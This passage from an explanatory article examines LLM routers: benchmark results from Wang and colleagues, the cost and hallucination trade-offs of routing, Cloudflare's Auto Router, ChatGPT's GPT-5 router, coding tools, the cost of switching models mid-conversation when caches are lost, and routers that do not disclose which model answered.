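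Wang and colleagues call this "accuracy hacking", which seems harsh, since it is a sensible way to save money if every right answer is valued equally. Their objection is stronger if long tasks are worth more than short ones, as a market report is usually worth more than a trivia answer. Long answers can also contain more invented details, so an operator worried about hallucination may not want to leave them to the weakest model.

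Topic routing benefits from the same effect, because answer length depends heavily on the type of task. At low budgets, a router that assigned one model to each benchmark beat the random mix when the researchers calculated its cost from the actual price of each answer. When they used each model's average price instead, the router tied with the random mix or lost to it.

They propose scoring routers differently, using average prices and testing a difficulty predictor within each benchmark rather than across all of them. They would also reward a router for escalating hard prompts, defined as those that at least half the models fail, whether or not the answer is correct. They argue that if no model can solve a prompt, users would still prefer the most capable one to try. They acknowledge that this is a judgement and treat that part of the proposal as optional.

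The proposed scoring rule could be a bad one for hallucination, because it would ignore false answers to hard prompts, where models have the most opportunity to give them. It would also favour the more capable model even if a less capable one would have declined to answer. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 is more accurate than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives about 17 more wrong answers per 100 questions. If Fable counts as the stronger model, the rule would reward a router for sending it the questions neither model can answer.

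### A router that avoids the patterns

To check whether the patterns are avoidable, Wang and colleagues built their own router, using Varshney and colleagues' method of predicting difficulty from an open model's activations. Prompts with predicted difficulty above a threshold go to Opus 5 and the rest go to Flash. The router sent harder prompts to the stronger model more often than chance, but its accuracy was within the margin of error of a random mix of the two models at every budget.

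Perfect knowledge of difficulty hardly helped either. At three budgets, a router that escalated prompts in order of true difficulty scored within 0.2 points of the random mix. Opus 5 led Flash by 7.2 points on the hard prompts, with a margin of error of 7.6, so there was little for a router to gain. When the researchers replaced Flash with gpt-oss-20b, perfect knowledge of difficulty lowered scores by 1.9 to 6.4 points, because the hardest prompts tended to have the longest and most expensive answers.

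The result rules out a large gain from sorting prompts by difficulty alone, at least with two models this close in accuracy. An oracle router, which always picks the right model, would still gain whenever only one of the two answers correctly, but the published averages don't show how often that happens.

### Testing whether models specialise

A large pool would make sense if models had different specialities. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the item-response model, so that the chance that model $i$ is right on prompt $j$ becomes

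$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - d_j + p_i \cdot f_j).$$

Here $f_j$ lists $k$ features of the prompt, and $p_i$ lists how much each feature helps or hurts the model. The features have no fixed names, but one might turn out to separate law prompts from programming prompts. The extra term lets the ranking of the models change from prompt to prompt.

Adding terms to the formula always improves its fit to old results, so the researchers hid one model's result on a prompt, estimated the prompt's difficulty and features from the other models' results, and predicted the hidden result. They measured the error as the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the formula gave to what actually happened. Going from no features to eight lowered this error from 0.27 to 0.24, with a margin of about 0.02 on each figure. This means the geometric mean of $P$ rose from about 76% to 79%.

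This effect is weak, even under favorable conditions. The formula could use other models' graded answers to the same prompt, while a real router has only the prompt.

The result seems to conflict with AA-Omniscience, where models from three laboratories led the six domains in November 2025, but some of those leads were probably too small to mean much. Wang and colleagues also tested models ranging from gpt-oss-20b to Opus 5, whose general ability varies so much that it hides smaller differences between subjects. They accept that specialities may matter more among leading models, and they found signs of specialisation in an older collection of results. Their test had only 100 academic knowledge questions, so a model's advantage in law would have been very hard to detect.

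The two tests also score answers differently. A model can lead a domain on AA-Omniscience through caution, but Wang and colleagues grade each answer only as right or wrong, so their test provides little evidence on whether models specialise in admitting ignorance. Rerunning their test on AA-Omniscience's results for each question, with admitting ignorance as a third outcome, would show whether the domain leads are real and whether they come from knowledge or caution.

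Weak specialisation is also compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that most of the oracle's advantage persists when models answer the same prompts again. Models may have lasting strengths on individual facts that aren't grouped by subject, which would be very hard to predict from a prompt.

### How far the test reaches

Right-or-wrong grading also limits the main result, because the gaps in the table show differences in accuracy, not hallucination. Only 100 of the 800 prompts were open factual questions of the kind that can lead a model to make something up. The researchers used only the vLLM router's choice of model, so the test also left out HaluGate's warnings.

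All the prompts were in English and came from benchmarks, so they may differ from what customers send. Each model answered each prompt once. Wang and colleagues work for Fastino Labs, an AI company, and included their own router in the comparison. This conflict of interest is less worrying because they report that their router did no better than chance on accuracy.

The products also keep changing. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* described new features of the Azure router and ways for customers to measure its cost and quality on their own work. Such testing makes sense for any of the six routers, since a customer's prompts may suit a router better or worse than these 800 did.

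### Cloudflare's Auto Router

Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites, launched a router a month after that test. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to save money. A classifier on Cloudflare's own network analyzes each request, and the router weighs the expected quality of each model's output against its price. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the classifier scores how complex and how ambiguous the request is, how much is at stake, and how much it depends on earlier context.

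In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten percentage points below Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost. If a request to Opus 5.5 costs 3 cents, the router saves $2 per 100 requests but causes ten more failures, so it saves money overall only if each extra failure costs less than 20 cents. A developer whose tests catch bad code at once might accept that, but a company that sends the answers to customers probably would not.

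The comparison with Opus 5.5 also leaves out the random-mix baseline. If a cheap model cost 4% as much as Opus 5.5, the same ratio as Flash to Opus 5, a random mix at a third of Opus 5.5's cost would send about 31% of requests to Opus 5.5 and the rest to the cheap model. This mix would lose less than ten points, and so do better than Auto Router, if the cheap model's success rate were less than about 14 points below Opus 5.5's.

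Of the four criteria, stakes are the most interesting for hallucination because they resemble the penalty $k$ for a wrong answer, which earlier examples applied equally to all prompts. A router that could estimate this penalty for each prompt might send a question about a drug dose to a cautious model and a question about a film to one that guesses. But this works only if the router can also identify which models are cautious. If it simply sends high-stakes prompts to a more capable model, that model may give a false answer more confidently.

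InfoQ reports that practitioners have also questioned how the router keeps track of a task's stakes over a long agent session, in which a model works through many steps. A developer might explain at the start that a program controls an insulin pump, and twenty requests later ask the agent to "change the limit to 50", which looks like a trivial edit on its own.

### ChatGPT and coding tools

OpenAI brought routing to a far larger public when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. For each message, a router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers, based on factors such as the difficulty of the request and whether the user had asked for careful thought. OpenAI reported fewer factual errors from the reasoning model, so the choice affected hallucination as well as speed. The router broke down for part of launch day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,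 said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest paid plans to the reasoning model.

Much of the business demand for routers comes from the cost of AI coding. Matan Grinberg, whose company Factory AI sells a router, told The Pragmatic Engineer's software newsletter, *The Pulse*, that demand had been "off the charts", especially from large companies, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. The newsletter's author asked a few developers about the automatic mode in GitHub's Copilot and heard little positive feedback.

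The company behind the coding tool Cursor reports better results from large trials with its users. One of the tool's automatic modes came close to Anthropic's Fable on user satisfaction at about 60% lower cost for teams, and another beat Opus 4.8 at about 36% lower cost. A great advantage of these trials is that they used real work. But users may not notice a false statement, so satisfaction has the same weakness as the ratings that bandits learn from.

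### The cost of switching in mid-conversation

Nearly all the tests described so far treat each prompt on its own, but in a conversation, the model has to read all the earlier text with each new message. Providers cache a model's internal representation of this text and charge much less for reading it again. Another model cannot use that cache, so when a router switches models, the new model's provider charges full price for the whole conversation.

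Prices from an example in LiteLLM's documentation show how this can cancel a saving. Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 and $5. Suppose the conversation so far is 50,000 tokens long, the next answer takes 1,000, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price.

| Choice for the next message | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
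| Stay with Opus 5 | 2.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Switch to Haiku 4.5 | 5.0 cents | 0.5 cents | 5.5 cents |
| Continue with Haiku 4.5 after switching | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents | 1.0 cent |
| Return to Opus 5 after its cache has expired | 25.0 cents | 2.5 cents | 27.5 cents |

Switching to a model at a fifth of the price costs slightly more than staying put for the first message, and saves money only if the conversation stays on the cheaper model for at least one more. Switching back and forth costs the most. A router that judges each message separately, as those in Wang and colleagues' test did, could therefore raise a customer's bill even when every switch down is to a cheaper model. Cursor gives this as one reason for testing with real users, since tests on stored answers leave out the cost of switching.

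The same cost is a reason not to switch to a more reliable model late in a conversation, even though that may be when the user first asks a question the original model can't answer correctly. A cascade also incurs this cost each time it escalates to another model.

Caching and routing can still work together. Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) credits the two together with a 68% cut in what the company pays for its automatic code reviewer. That figure doesn't show how much of the saving came from routing.

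### Changing models and hidden choices

A router also becomes outdated as the available models change. Orca sent 37 of its 800 prompts to models that OpenRouter did not offer. The researchers ran seven of these prompts through OpenAI, but providers had withdrawn the models for the other 30, so those prompts had to be left out of Orca's score.

Promptly updating a router's pool with new models may do more for accuracy than improving how the router chooses among them. At the price of OpenRouter's cheapest setting, a random mix of Flash and Opus 5 scored 3.6 points higher than a random mix of Luna and Sol, although Flash came out only five weeks after Luna and Sol. No router in the test beat a random mix by nearly that much.

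A new version of a model needs testing for hallucination as much as an entirely new model does. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 but also gave slightly more wrong answers. A router that still relied on Fable 5's record would underestimate both the new version's accuracy and its number of wrong answers. An operator can avoid this by testing the new version on the router's labelled prompts.

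Users may not know which model they are relying on. Wang and colleagues had to leave out Fugu, a router from the Japanese company Sakana AI, because it does not disclose which models it chooses. LiteLLM's gateway attaches the model's name and the cost to every response, so a developer can trace a false answer to the model that produced it. The application's users see that name only if the developer displays it. Without it, a lawyer who knows from experience that one model makes up court cases cannot tell which answers to check most carefully.
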